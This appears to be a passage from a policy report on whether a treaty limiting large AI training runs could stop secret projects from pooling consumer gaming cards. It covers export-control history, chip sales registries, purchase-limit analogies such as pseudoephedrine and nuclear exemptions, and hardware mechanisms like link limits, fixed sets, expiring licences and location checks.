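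The limit was about a hundred times the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. Under the draft's assumptions, 1,700 H100s would reach its ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a week. BIS could set the limit this high because it was trying to control where the largest clusters went, and 1,700 H100s is small by comparison.

The cap also covered only one year's purchases, so a recipient who bought the maximum three years in a row would have had about 5,100 H100s without ever needing a licence. A yearly cap suits a customs authority, which sees shipments. A verifier would also have to count chips from earlier years, because it needs to know how much hardware a project can use at once.

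Nobody found out how well the exemption worked, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. These dates come from *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress.

BIS took another year and a half to formally repeal the rule. Part of its text was still in the online federal code in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*), and the repeal came in November (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The diffusion rule therefore shows how an agency might write an exemption by quantity, but not whether buyers would comply with one.

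### The stockpiling forecast

Around 2024, IAPS estimated how many gaming cards China could gather if it tried, using simulations to compare three scenarios up to 2035. The results are forecasts from that time, not a record of what China did.

- In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the United States mostly succeeded in limiting Chinese chip production and didn't change its policy on gaming cards much.
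- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and can still buy from most of the market. IAPS thought this implausible, since BIS would react to imports on that scale, and used it as an upper bound.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, legal supply shrinks and the buyers have to get some of their cards through illicit trade.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by roughly a factor of three. That would help, but it would still leave far more than the roughly 39,000 cards that could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days at the efficiency of the Pluralis run.

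According to IAPS, with a stockpile of that size China could quickly have trained a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, and within five years could have matched the compute that IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. A rough calculation supports the first claim. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A million cards running at 20% of their theoretical speed would perform that much computation in about eight days.

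IAPS still expected the stockpile to fall short of the frontier. It forecast that a million new cards would train models as fast as about 330,000 data-centre chips in 2025, but only as fast as 200,000 in 2035. Older cards in the stockpile would do worse because they would be competing with newer data-centre chips. IAPS estimated that the whole stockpile would have at most about a fifth of the computing power of China's domestically made AI chips.

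This is fairly reassuring for an export control meant to keep the United States ahead, because gaming cards would not have let China catch up. It is much less reassuring for a fixed ban on large training runs, because a project can be years behind the frontier and still exceed the limit.

IAPS suggested that BIS track where the cards go, deny the exemption to blacklisted companies and to any future card very well suited to AI, and require exporters to check their customers more carefully. It didn't recommend ending the exemption. Manufacturers could void the warranty of cards that turn up in data centres in countries of concern, stop providing software updates for them, and make gaming cards more different from data-centre chips. These measures would barely affect ordinary gamers. Losing the warranty might deter a small company, but presumably not a government determined to build a secret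 cluster.

### Rebuilt cards and smuggled chips

The part of the study about small-scale use has held up best. When IAPS wrote it, news reports already described Chinese workshops that rebuilt gaming cards for AI servers, adding memory or changing their shape to suit a data centre, and resellers who stockpiled such cards. The later use of the V2 fits that pattern. Neither IAPS's summary nor The Next Web gives a total number of cards or names a large model trained on them, so the evidence shows that the practice exists but not how much computing it provides.

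Rebuilding matters to rule-writers because it changes two features that separate gaming cards from data-centre chips. A verifier that limits the memory in a cluster but relies on manufacturers' data sheets will underestimate how much the rebuilt cards can hold, so inspectors would have to check the cards themselves. The "designed or marketed" test has the same problem, because a workshop's changes don't alter how Nvidia designed or marketed the card.

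The evidence on smuggled data-centre chips is much better. Epoch AI found that indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected cases, is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. So Chinese buyers who wanted restricted computing power had an illegal alternative to gaming cards, and they evidently used it on a large scale.

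A legal alternative opened in January 2026, when the American government began to consider licences for some data-centre chips case by case under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS set the limits at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which made Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, eligible for this review. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that exporting the maximum of 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power in 2026 by over 250% compared with what it would otherwise have had.

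890,000 H200s have the same raw speed as nearly six million of the gaming cards used in the earlier calculation of the floor. A single policy change could therefore have supplied more computing power than a very large stockpile of gaming cards. But by May 2026, President Trump was complaining that China had blocked purchases of H200s that the United States had approved.

Companies can also rent chips in other countries. BIS noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China, but its controls applied mainly to shipments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals in January, when the government allowed H200 sales while Congress considered restricting remote access. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote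 Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The rule also extended the licence requirement for chip exports to cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass the chips on.

IAPS had predicted that interest in gaming cards would depend largely on Chinese-made chips, and also on smuggling and foreign cloud services. By 2026, the Chinese government was confident enough in its own chips to turn Nvidia's products away. Smugglers had brought in hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, and American officials were worried enough about cloud services to regulate them. A massive stockpile of gaming cards would have made little sense under those conditions, and none of the reports describes one.

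### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States had faced the problem of aggregation before. From the 1990s it restricted exports of high-performance computers, which countries such as China and Russia could use to design weapons. Exporters needed a licence for any single computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The performance limit on computers that customers in China could buy without a licence rose quickly. In January 1996, it was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers and 2,000 for military ones. In August 2000, it rose to 28,000 for both. By January 2002, it was 190,000, 27 times the civilian limit six years earlier.

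The government justified these increases by pointing to computers that would soon be widely available. In the summer of 2000, computer companies expected to sell machines of 26,000 MTOPS in large numbers by early 2001. Officials thought they couldn't control such common products, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. But buyers could connect many ordinary machines into a cluster. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had already used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single computer.

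GAO concluded that the controls were "ineffective" because they covered individual machines and could not stop countries from combining uncontrolled ones into clusters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had warned earlier that year that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO's examples included a cluster at a research centre in India. Another Indian institution, which the Commerce Department had blacklisted over weapons concerns, was advertising its own design for joining workstations.

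Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without the software that came with a commercial supercomputer, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Better software later made this much easier. Methods such as DiLoCo and Agora have so far had a similar effect on training over slow links, reducing obstacles that once seemed to make it safe to exempt gaming cards.

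MTOPS was also a poor measure because it depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and largely ignored memory and the links between processors. At a meeting in 1997, experts found that real performance could differ from the official figure by a factor of two. A Commerce Department advisory committee had looked at three alternatives. But a better rating for one machine doesn't count how many machines someone has, and GAO found that none of the alternatives would solve the problem of clusters.

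GAO recommended that an expert panel examine these alternatives and nine other ideas. The Commerce and Defense Departments said they were already studying the matter, but neither gave details when GAO asked. After the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis. By then, the limit was well above the performance of the clusters that had caused concern in 2000, and because it applied to single machines, it still did not restrict the size of a cluster.

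GAO showed that other countries could get computing power above the controls' limit, but not that they had used it to build better weapons. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had tried to find out which countries could use such computers productively, but the American government couldn't provide enough information to answer the question. So nobody knew how much military harm followed from the controls' failure.

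The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defined high-performance computers to include clusters of easily available personal computers as well as single supercomputers. That definition would have suited the problem better. MIRI's draft treaty takes the same approach by adding up the speed of all the chips in a cluster. But a customs officer can't apply such a definition to a shipment of ordinary computers, because the cluster doesn't exist until somebody connects them.

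### How a verification agreement would differ

A verifier could inspect chips inside China, which BIS mostly can't do. BIS's main opportunity to check a chip is before export, and China never consented to the controls, so it has no duty to report what happens to the chips inside its borders. Under a verification agreement, both China and the United States would have to declare their data centres and admit inspectors. Smugglers would then have to deceive both governments instead of only the US government, so the smuggling figures probably overstate how many data-centre chips could disappear after an agreement took effect. The verifier's advantage over BIS would be much smaller if the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat.

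BIS also has modest resources. When IAPS wrote its study, the agency's budget was $191 million, and IAPS described it as short-staffed and reliant on outdated tools. A failure by BIS doesn't prove that a better-funded agency would also fail.

In other ways, export control is easier than verification. Its purpose is to slow a rival down, so every chip stopped helps even if many others get through, whereas one hidden cluster can defeat a ban on training above a fixed size. Export controls also don't restrict domestic buyers. An American company can fill a hall with gaming cards without telling BIS, but a verifier would have to watch for such halls in every member country.

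The biggest difference between export controls and a treaty is that Chinese companies under export controls had better options than gaming cards for large-scale training. They could smuggle data-centre chips, rent them abroad or buy Chinese ones. An effective agreement would remove those options by registering and inspecting data-centre chips in both China and the United States. Gaming cards would then be among the best chips that a secret project could still buy legally, so their apparently small role in Chinese AI so far is weak evidence that an exemption would be safe under a treaty.

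## Can sales and ownership records stop aggregation?

If a treaty put data-centre chips under inspection, a secret project that turned to gaming cards would still have to get them from someone. Most sellers already keep sales records, so a verifier might notice an unusual collection of cards before anyone used it to train a model. The verifier's chances of noticing depend on who makes the records, when in a chip's life they make them, and how long the records stay accurate.

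### From the factory to the scrap heap

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Shavit suggests that a verifier could film key machines there continuously, an approach borrowed from the oversight of nuclear fuel production. The factory makes chips on wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, and sends the wafers to other companies for cutting and packaging. More firms do this work than make wafers, so Shavit wants secure transport between companies. If wafers went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible.

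A verifier can also count data-centre chips by tracking their high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make this memory, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging. If memory deliveries imply more finished chips than the factories report, something is wrong. Gaming cards use neither this memory nor this packaging, so a verifier would have to rely on the factories' count and the designers' sales figures.

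The two kinds of chip reach their owners by different routes. According to *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a study by the research group Convergence Analysis, Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so a government could register nearly all new ones by working with two or three companies. Most of these chips go to data-centre operators. Nvidia and AMD also design most gaming cards, but other companies build many of them and sell them to distributors, who supply shops and computer makers. Each business can record what it sold to the next.

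Ownership records for consumer graphics cards usually end at the retail sale. A shop that takes cash may not know who bought a card, and nobody records it when the buyer later resells the card or throws it away. Shavit's directory would record resales and disposals of data-centre chips, and the verifier could investigate any owner who lost or destroyed a large number.

### Shavit's directory and a "reasonable effort"

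Random inspections would test Shavit's owner directory as well as the chips. If a chip's registered owner can't produce it, the directory contains an error or a lie. The exemption for private individuals' data-centre chips works only while those chips remain a small fraction of the total. A verifier could check this from sales totals without knowing buyers' names.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and 0.1% of that is about 20,000 chips. If one group gathered that many H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months at the efficiency that MIRI's draft treaty assumes. The exemption therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a percentage. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), comes closer to an absolute limit by suggesting an exemption for purchases of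 eight chips or fewer, but it too requires only that this part of the market stay small.

Registries are a standard part of verification proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten find a registry of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compare. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), also describes one, although they don't count it. A central database would store every powerful chip's serial number, ownership history, location and declared purpose, and customs officers would seize chips that were not in it.

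MIRI's draft is less strict about chips outside large clusters. Under it, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters above its limit. In notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, the drafters explain that private citizens might build such a cluster from "loose" chips. They considered having all these chips and sales registered but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters, and count on whistleblowers to help reveal new clusters.

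Relying on sales and ownership records is reasonable for data-centre chips, though perhaps optimistic. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. Mandatory declarations would presumably shrink that number, but nobody knows by how much.

The argument doesn't work for gaming cards, because nearly all of the roughly 170 million in use are loose. The notes are also unclear about whether "more than one H100-equivalent" describes a single chip or a whole sale. No current gaming card is that fast, so a rule about single chips would cover none of them. A rule about whole sales would cover an order of five RTX 5090s if gaming cards counted as AI chips.

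### Three ways to keep records

A government could extend record-keeping to gaming cards by registering every card, requiring sellers to report only bulk purchases, or having sellers check and record each buyer's identity.

| | Register every card | Report bulk purchases | Check identity at sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on an ordinary buyer | name and cards owned, for as long as the cards exist | none | name and purchase, in the seller's files |
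| What it would catch | large declared holdings, and missing cards if inspectors look for them | large orders from one seller | banned buyers, and repeat buyers if sellers compare files |
| Second-hand sales | covered only if private sellers report them | missed, except large sales by dealers | missed, except sales by dealers |
| Cards already sold | covered only if owners come forward | missed | missed |

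Registration is the most promising option, but it would have added 44.8 million entries in 2025 alone, one for each card shipped, nearly all for people who did nothing of interest to a verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that if people could pool gaming cards for large training runs, reducing that risk could create major privacy problems.

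A registry is only useful if somebody checks it. CNAS proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips and regularly ask randomly chosen owners to produce theirs. Owners could post a chip to one of 30 American trade offices, where staff would check its ID and look for tampering. To be 90% sure of noticing that N chips out of a stock of S have gone missing, the agency has to inspect

ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − N/S)

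If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, inspecting 229 at random would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. CNAS proposes doing this twice a year and estimates that a programme with room for growth would cost about $11 million annually, mostly for staff. These inspections are much simpler than those in Shavit's framework because staff only check that the owner still has the chip, not what it computed.

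By the same formula, inspectors would have to check only about 10,000 gaming cards to notice that about 39,000 of 170 million had left their registered owners. At the efficiency of the Pluralis run, 39,000 cards could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. On average, two or three of the 10,000 cards checked would have gone to the secret project. But if just 1% of all owners had sold or thrown away a card without telling the registry, about a hundred other cards in the sample would also be missing, and inspectors would have to follow up every case to find the few that mattered. In CNAS's example, the same error rate would produce only two or three false leads, and data-centre operators probably keep better records than gamers do.

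Transfer reporting is difficult to enforce even for businesses. Convergence Analysis notes that the United States has required American organisations to report transfers of military technology but has no precedent for enforcing such reports between two foreign organisations. The United States could threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, but allies would probably object. A treaty would ease this problem because each member could require reports within its own borders.

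Reporting only bulk orders avoids most of the intrusion. CNAS recommends a similar rule for AI chips, under which exporters would need a licence for high-volume sales. BIS would normally grant it, but the exporter might have to visit the buyer's premises and include a contract term requiring the buyer to get any necessary licence before reselling. For gaming cards, a duty to report orders of 20 or more would affect computer shops, animation studios and some schools, but hardly any gamers. To buy 39,000 cards in orders of fewer than 20, a project would have to place more than 2,000 orders.

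Each seller sees only its own orders, so 2,000 small orders would probably go unnoticed unless somebody added them up. American export law already forbids splitting an order to stay under one of its value limits, but CNAS admits that smugglers could ignore the ban. A reporting rule therefore has to count everything a buyer has acquired from all sellers over several years. This means keeping some data on people who have bought only a few cards, which makes the design less appealing.

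Identity checks are routine for large sales of AI chips. Fudan University describes American guidance that exporters should confirm a customer's business record and source of funds, and find out whether the ultimate owner has ties to an embargoed country. A later CNAS paper, summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), recommends that chip companies also verify customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract, ask where and how customers plan to use the chips, and audit distributors' sales data.

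Most of this makes little sense for someone buying one card to play games. A shop can check an identity document, but it can't investigate every customer's finances for a $2,000 sale. The distributor audits are more promising. Distributors handle cards by the thousand and deal mainly with other businesses, so audits could reveal a shop that ordered far more cards than it plausibly sold to the public, without giving the verifier any gamer's name.

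### Chips already sold

None of these designs by itself covers chips sold before it takes effect. CNAS (2024) wrote that neither exporters nor American officials had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. Scher and Thiergart therefore urged governments to start tracking existing chips before any treaty, including resales of H100s. They also suggested giving universities and small companies tax incentives or other support to move their chips into large data centres. This would reduce the number of chips held elsewhere without forcing anyone to register chips kept at home.

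A registry that covered only new cards might include most gaming cards in use after four or five years, because the current stock equals nearly four years of sales at the 2025 rate. The unregistered cards would still work, but they would be older and slower on average. A verifier could accept this delay if registration began well before the treaty required the records, but a government reacting to an emergency could not wait that long.

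### When the customer rents

An owner directory lists the company that owns a chip, not the customers who rent it, so the cloud provider has to check those customers' identities. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue that the provider is better placed to do this than a chip seller. A seller has no control over the chip after the sale, while a provider can cut a customer off at any time and knows how much compute each customer uses because it bills by the hour.

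Heim and Egan propose checks like those banks make. A provider would receive an internal alert when a customer reached, say, 50% and then 80% of a compute threshold. It would have to verify the customer's identity and real owners before the customer reached the threshold, or else end access. Heim and Egan took their threshold, 10^26 FLOP, from the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. The rule on remote access that BIS issued in November 2026 concerns customers from embargoed countries and doesn't require identity checks on all large customers.

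Customer checks with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect few customers. Heim and Egan estimated that a training run of that size would cost at least $350 million to rent in 2023, so the checks would cost far less than those in American and Canadian finance, where companies spent $56.7 billion on them in 2022. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the level of the ban in MIRI's draft, would affect many more customers, because a run of that size would cost about $3.5 million at the same prices and efficiency, and many ordinary companies spend that much on computing.

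A customer can also split the work among several providers and stay below the threshold with each. Splitting the work has become more useful since Heim and Egan wrote, because low-communication training lets chips in different data centres work on one model. Each participant in training Covenant-72B needed only a server with eight B200s, so a provider that rented out one such server would have seen nothing unusual.

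Heim and Egan want providers to compare their lists of customers near the threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would show a provider which of its customers were also heavy users elsewhere without revealing its competitors' other customers. The comparison works only if a customer appears under the same name on each list, so providers also need to know who ultimately owns each company. Heim and Egan also want providers to report every six months how much compute customers in each region had rented. A sudden rise in small contracts might be a warning sign even if no single customer stood out.

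Websites where private owners rent out their gaming cards would need the same duties, because the website can tell when a customer is using a thousand cards, while the owner of one of them can't. Shops could also use private set intersection to find buyers close to a purchase limit without creating a central list of all card owners, but each shop would first have to record who its customers are.

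### Purchase limits on pseudoephedrine

The United States has tried retail limits on pseudoephedrine, another product that is almost always harmless in small amounts. It is a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines and the main ingredient of much illegally made methamphetamine. Oklahoma began restricting retail sales in 2004, and more than 30 other states had followed by November 2005. A 2006 federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. It also required shops to keep the medicine behind the counter, check the buyer's identity and record the sale in a logbook with the buyer's name, address and signature.

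GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) found that the limits on pseudoephedrine sales seemed to work at first. Police reported more than 24,000 incidents involving methamphetamine labs in 2004, including abandoned equipment and dump sites, but only about 7,000 in 2007. Officials attributed most of the drop to the sales limits. By 2010 the number had risen above 15,000. Officials blamed a new way of making the drug that needed less pseudoephedrine, and groups whose members each bought the legal amount and then pooled it.

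Several states replaced paper logbooks with electronic systems that linked all their pharmacies and blocked any sale above the limit. In 2011 the largest system, which then covered eleven states, blocked about 435,000 purchases, or one for every 36 that it allowed. The number of labs rose anyway. In the three states with the longest experience of electronic tracking, it changed as follows:

| State | Incidents in the year tracking began | Incidents in 2011 |
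|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 442 (2008) | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 223 (2006) | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 903 (2006) | 2,326 |

The systems stopped individuals from buying too much, as intended, but couldn't stop groups whose members each stayed within the limit. False identity documents weakened them further. In one Tennessee case, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities, and the system blocked only one of their purchases. Police discovered the group through a routine traffic stop.

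The records were still useful as evidence. Police used them to estimate how much a suspect had bought and to find shops that might have video of the sales. But officials in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that blocking sales had lost them leads. Under their earlier systems, people who bought too much had identified themselves as suspects, and police could get a warrant. After the change, buyers stopped at the limit. A verifier might therefore learn more from a rule that lets large chip purchases through and quietly reports them than from one that blocks them.

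Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Lab incidents fell in both states, and local police officials attributed this largely to the new laws. A report by the Tennessee Comptroller (2014) quotes a police chief who saw fewer labs and less pooling after towns in one county introduced their own rules. GAO studied only six states closely and warns against generalising from them. Still, the contrast suggests that individual purchase limits reduce casual misuse but don't stop groups that pool their purchases, and that requiring permission for every purchase works better. The equivalent for chips would be a permit for each gaming card, which would effectively abolish the exemption.

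Large training runs would be harder to supply in this way than small drug labs. A few friends can buy enough medicine for a small lab. If each buyer could own four gaming cards, a project that needed 39,000 cards would need nearly 10,000 buyers, and any of them might talk. Even a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would need 3,900 cards, would take almost 1,000 buyers. Purchase limits are therefore likely to work better against training runs above a high threshold than pseudoephedrine limits worked against drug labs. Better training methods would weaken the limits, as the new way of making the drug did, by reducing the number of cards, and therefore buyers, that a project needs.

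Medicine also gets used up, while a card works for years. A monthly limit of four cards would let one person collect 144 in three years. A limit on chips would have to apply to how many a person owns, and sellers would have to keep their records for as long as the cards were useful.

### Could the law cap an owner's total?

The International Atomic Energy Agency also exempts small quantities of nuclear material, but it limits the total for a whole country. Under its model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a country accepts safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The government can ask for exemptions, but the country's total exempt material must stay below fixed amounts at any one time. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium together is one kilogram. Uranium with lower enrichment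 counts for less toward that limit, much as a slow chip counts as a fraction of an H100.

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, the US government can request an exemption for small items such as the few grams of material in an instrument's sensor. Nobody has to treat the instrument's owner as a suspect, because the government is responsible for the total. Safeguards rules can also deal with split shipments. The Vatican's published agreement requires it to report uranium exports for non-nuclear uses if they exceed ten tonnes, either in one shipment or in smaller shipments to the same country over a year.

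The nuclear exemption is safe because a government that gathered all its exempt material would still have far less than the eight kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. An exemption for gaming cards can't meet that standard. A country with 39,000 cards could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and companies ship more cards than that every day.

A national cap is more realistic for small holdings of data-centre chips. Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft, 32 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, 320 could reach 10^25, and 3,200 could reach 10^26. A country could perhaps manage with 3,200 exempt H100s for its universities and small companies, but 32 would hardly be enough, since two clusters of the size the draft exempts would use up that allowance.

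American export policy already includes a different kind of national cap. According to CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, a January 2026 rule limits exports of each eligible chip to China to 50% of the number the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States. The government can enforce this using manufacturers' sales totals, without data on individual buyers. But the cap applies only to new shipments and grows with American sales, so it doesn't limit how much hardware China has in total.

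A cap on each owner would need more information. Convergence Analysis expects a registry to make compute limits for individual organisations feasible. That seems right for data-centre chips, which come from few sellers and mostly belong to businesses. The law would have to treat companies under common control as one owner. The short-lived 2025 export rule exempted small orders, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identified purchases through third-party companies under that exemption as one of the few remaining loopholes.

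A cap on how many gaming cards an owner can hold undeclared could work without a registry if it were high enough that ordinary buyers had nothing to report. A government could set the cap at, say, 75 fast cards, the most that MIRI's speed limit would exempt, and make it an offence to control more without declaring them. Sellers would report bulk orders, auditors would check distributors, and a studio or university above the cap would file a declaration. The cap would not reveal a project that acquired its cards in small lots, but as with MIRI's cluster limit, investigators who found the cards by other means could act on the undeclared holding alone.

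## Can limits built into chips prevent aggregation?

Sales records can miss a project that buys its cards a few at a time, but a limit built into every card would apply no matter how the owner got the card. Ideally, the limit would let a single card handle games, video editing or a small AI model at full speed, but make ten thousand cards poor at training a large model together.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports or restricts how people use the chip. In a 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne and colleagues proposed applying export rules on AI chips through the chips themselves and updating those rules with software. Nearly all the later research also concerns data-centre chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Such mechanisms are harder to apply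 to gaming cards, because current cards have no fast links reserved for other chips and most are in homes that nobody inspects.

### Slower links

A gaming card exchanges data with the rest of the computer through a slot on the main circuit board. Some older cards also had a connector for joining two of them directly. The one on Nvidia's RTX 3090, from 2020, carried 112.5 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia left it off the RTX 4090 two years later. A limit of this kind needs no new technology, and a verifier can check it by reading the data sheet, without learning anything about the owner.

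The slot has since become faster than the connector that Nvidia removed, and on the RTX 5090 it carries 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. A rule could require makers to slow the slot, but games load their data through it. It might be better to slow only outgoing data, because a gaming card receives much more than it sends back, while joint training needs traffic both ways. A card limited to sending about 2 gigabytes a second, enough for uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames a second, could still do most of what people do at home, but it would send data to other cards 32 times more slowly than an RTX 5090 can now.

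Low-communication training avoids most of these limits because it can run over ordinary internet connections. The typical contributor to the Pluralis run had a connection of 703 megabits (88 megabytes) per second, and a card limited to 2 gigabytes per second would still transfer data over 20 times faster than that. A rule could limit the card's PCIe slot to 88 megabytes per second in both directions, but an RTX 5090 would then take six minutes to fill its memory instead of half a second, making it almost useless for games.

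The milder limit would still hinder an owner who puts all the cards in one building. Data-centre runs commonly achieve about 40% of their chips' theoretical speed. If the limit reduced this to the 20% that the Pluralis run achieved, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take 39,000 cards instead of about 20,000. Buying twice as many cards would make discovery more likely, but a state could afford them.

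### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a more selective limit in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). In a "fixed set", chips have fast links only within an approved group. One way to build it would be:

1. The maker puts a secret key into each chip and signs a list of the chips that belong together.
2. When the machine starts, each chip checks that its neighbours hold the keys on the list.
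3. Chips on the list exchange data at full speed, and all other connections are slow.
4. An owner who replaces a broken chip gets a new signed list from the maker or the verifier.

The verifier learns which chips belong together but not what they compute. As long as the keys stay secret, it can rule out any fast cluster larger than the biggest approved set. Limiting sets to 16 H100s would enforce the cluster limit in MIRI's draft treaty through hardware, though owners could still join several sets over slow links.

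Gaming cards could come in sets of one, or sets of up to four for workstations. Their only connection is the slot, so cards in a set would have to encrypt the data they send each other, and the slow outgoing limit would apply to all other outgoing data.

Fixed sets would also limit the size of the model that each set could train on its own. Four RTX 5090s have 128 GB of memory, enough to train a model of about 9 billion parameters at the 14 bytes per parameter that Rahman's figures imply. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a run of 10^25 FLOP on such a model would use about 180 trillion tokens, or 20,000 per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla research found that about 20 tokens per parameter was the most efficient. To get a better model from the same compute, a project would have to split a larger one between sets.

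Fixed sets would therefore push violators towards a method that nobody has publicly tested on gaming cards with a model larger than the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis model. How long that remains useful depends on how quickly the software improves.

### Licences that expire

The RAND paper also describes offline licensing. A licence is a signed file that allows one particular chip to run for a limited time or number of operations. The owner can carry the file to the chip by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and slows or stops when it runs out. To get a new licence, the owner might have to show that all registered chips are still in place, and the issuer could refuse anyone who had broken the rules.

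The chip needs a counter that its owner can't reset. Ansari compares three designs:

- James Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences independently. A block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The weakness is that every block is physically exposed.
- A separate "guarantee processor" could sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor everything that goes in or out. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
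- Makers could reuse the counters that an H100 already has for operations and link traffic. This would cost least, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheats, because engineers designed those counters for finding faults.

A licence restricts each chip separately, so it prevents aggregation only if the issuer knows who owns which chips or if the allowance is small. For gaming cards, the allowance would have to be well below the card's capacity, since the Pluralis run used only about 20% of it. Someone who plays games for four hours a day at 30% of the card's arithmetic speed uses 5% of what the card could do in a month. An allowance of 5% would force a secret project to use four times as many cards, about 156,000 instead of 39,000. But it would also stop an animator who renders films overnight, unless the animator applied for a larger allowance.

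With monthly renewals, 170 million cards would need about two billion licences a year. Software could issue them automatically, but if it wrongly refused one in a thousand, 170,000 people's cards would stop working each month.

### Location checks by signal delay

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the check from several servers narrows down the area. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply but can't make the reply arrive early. The check shows where the key is, so it is reliable only if the key can't leave the chip.

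rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a set of proposals for BIS, describes this as one of the few mechanisms that could come soon, because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. O'Gara and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect it to reduce paperwork for honest owners, who could prove that their chips hadn't gone to forbidden buyers.

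Checking a card's location by network delay is much less useful against aggregation. To show that two cards are within 100 metres of each other, a server would have to measure delays to within less than a microsecond, and internet delays often vary by a thousand times that much. There is about one gaming card for every 50 people in the world, so a city of ten million would have around 200,000. A check that identified only the city could not distinguish 39,000 cards in a warehouse from cards in people's bedrooms.

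An offline card can't respond to a location check. A strict rule would therefore have to slow any card that had not responded for some time, which would make the check work like a licence that has to be renewed.

### A monitored host processor

Shavit also suggests fitting consumer chips with a monitored host processor if they become practical for large-scale training. The host, normally the computer's main processor, sends a graphics card its programs and data, so a trustworthy host could keep the log and the card would need no logging function. The host could save fingerprints of the card's memory, as the firmware on data-centre chips would, and sign them so that nobody could alter them later.

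The verifier would learn more from this than from any of the other mechanisms, because an inspector could use the fingerprints to find out which training run a card had taken part in. But the card would have to work only with its own host, so makers would need to attach the two permanently or pair them with secret keys. The verifier would also have to read the logs, either by inspecting private homes or by collecting them over the internet.

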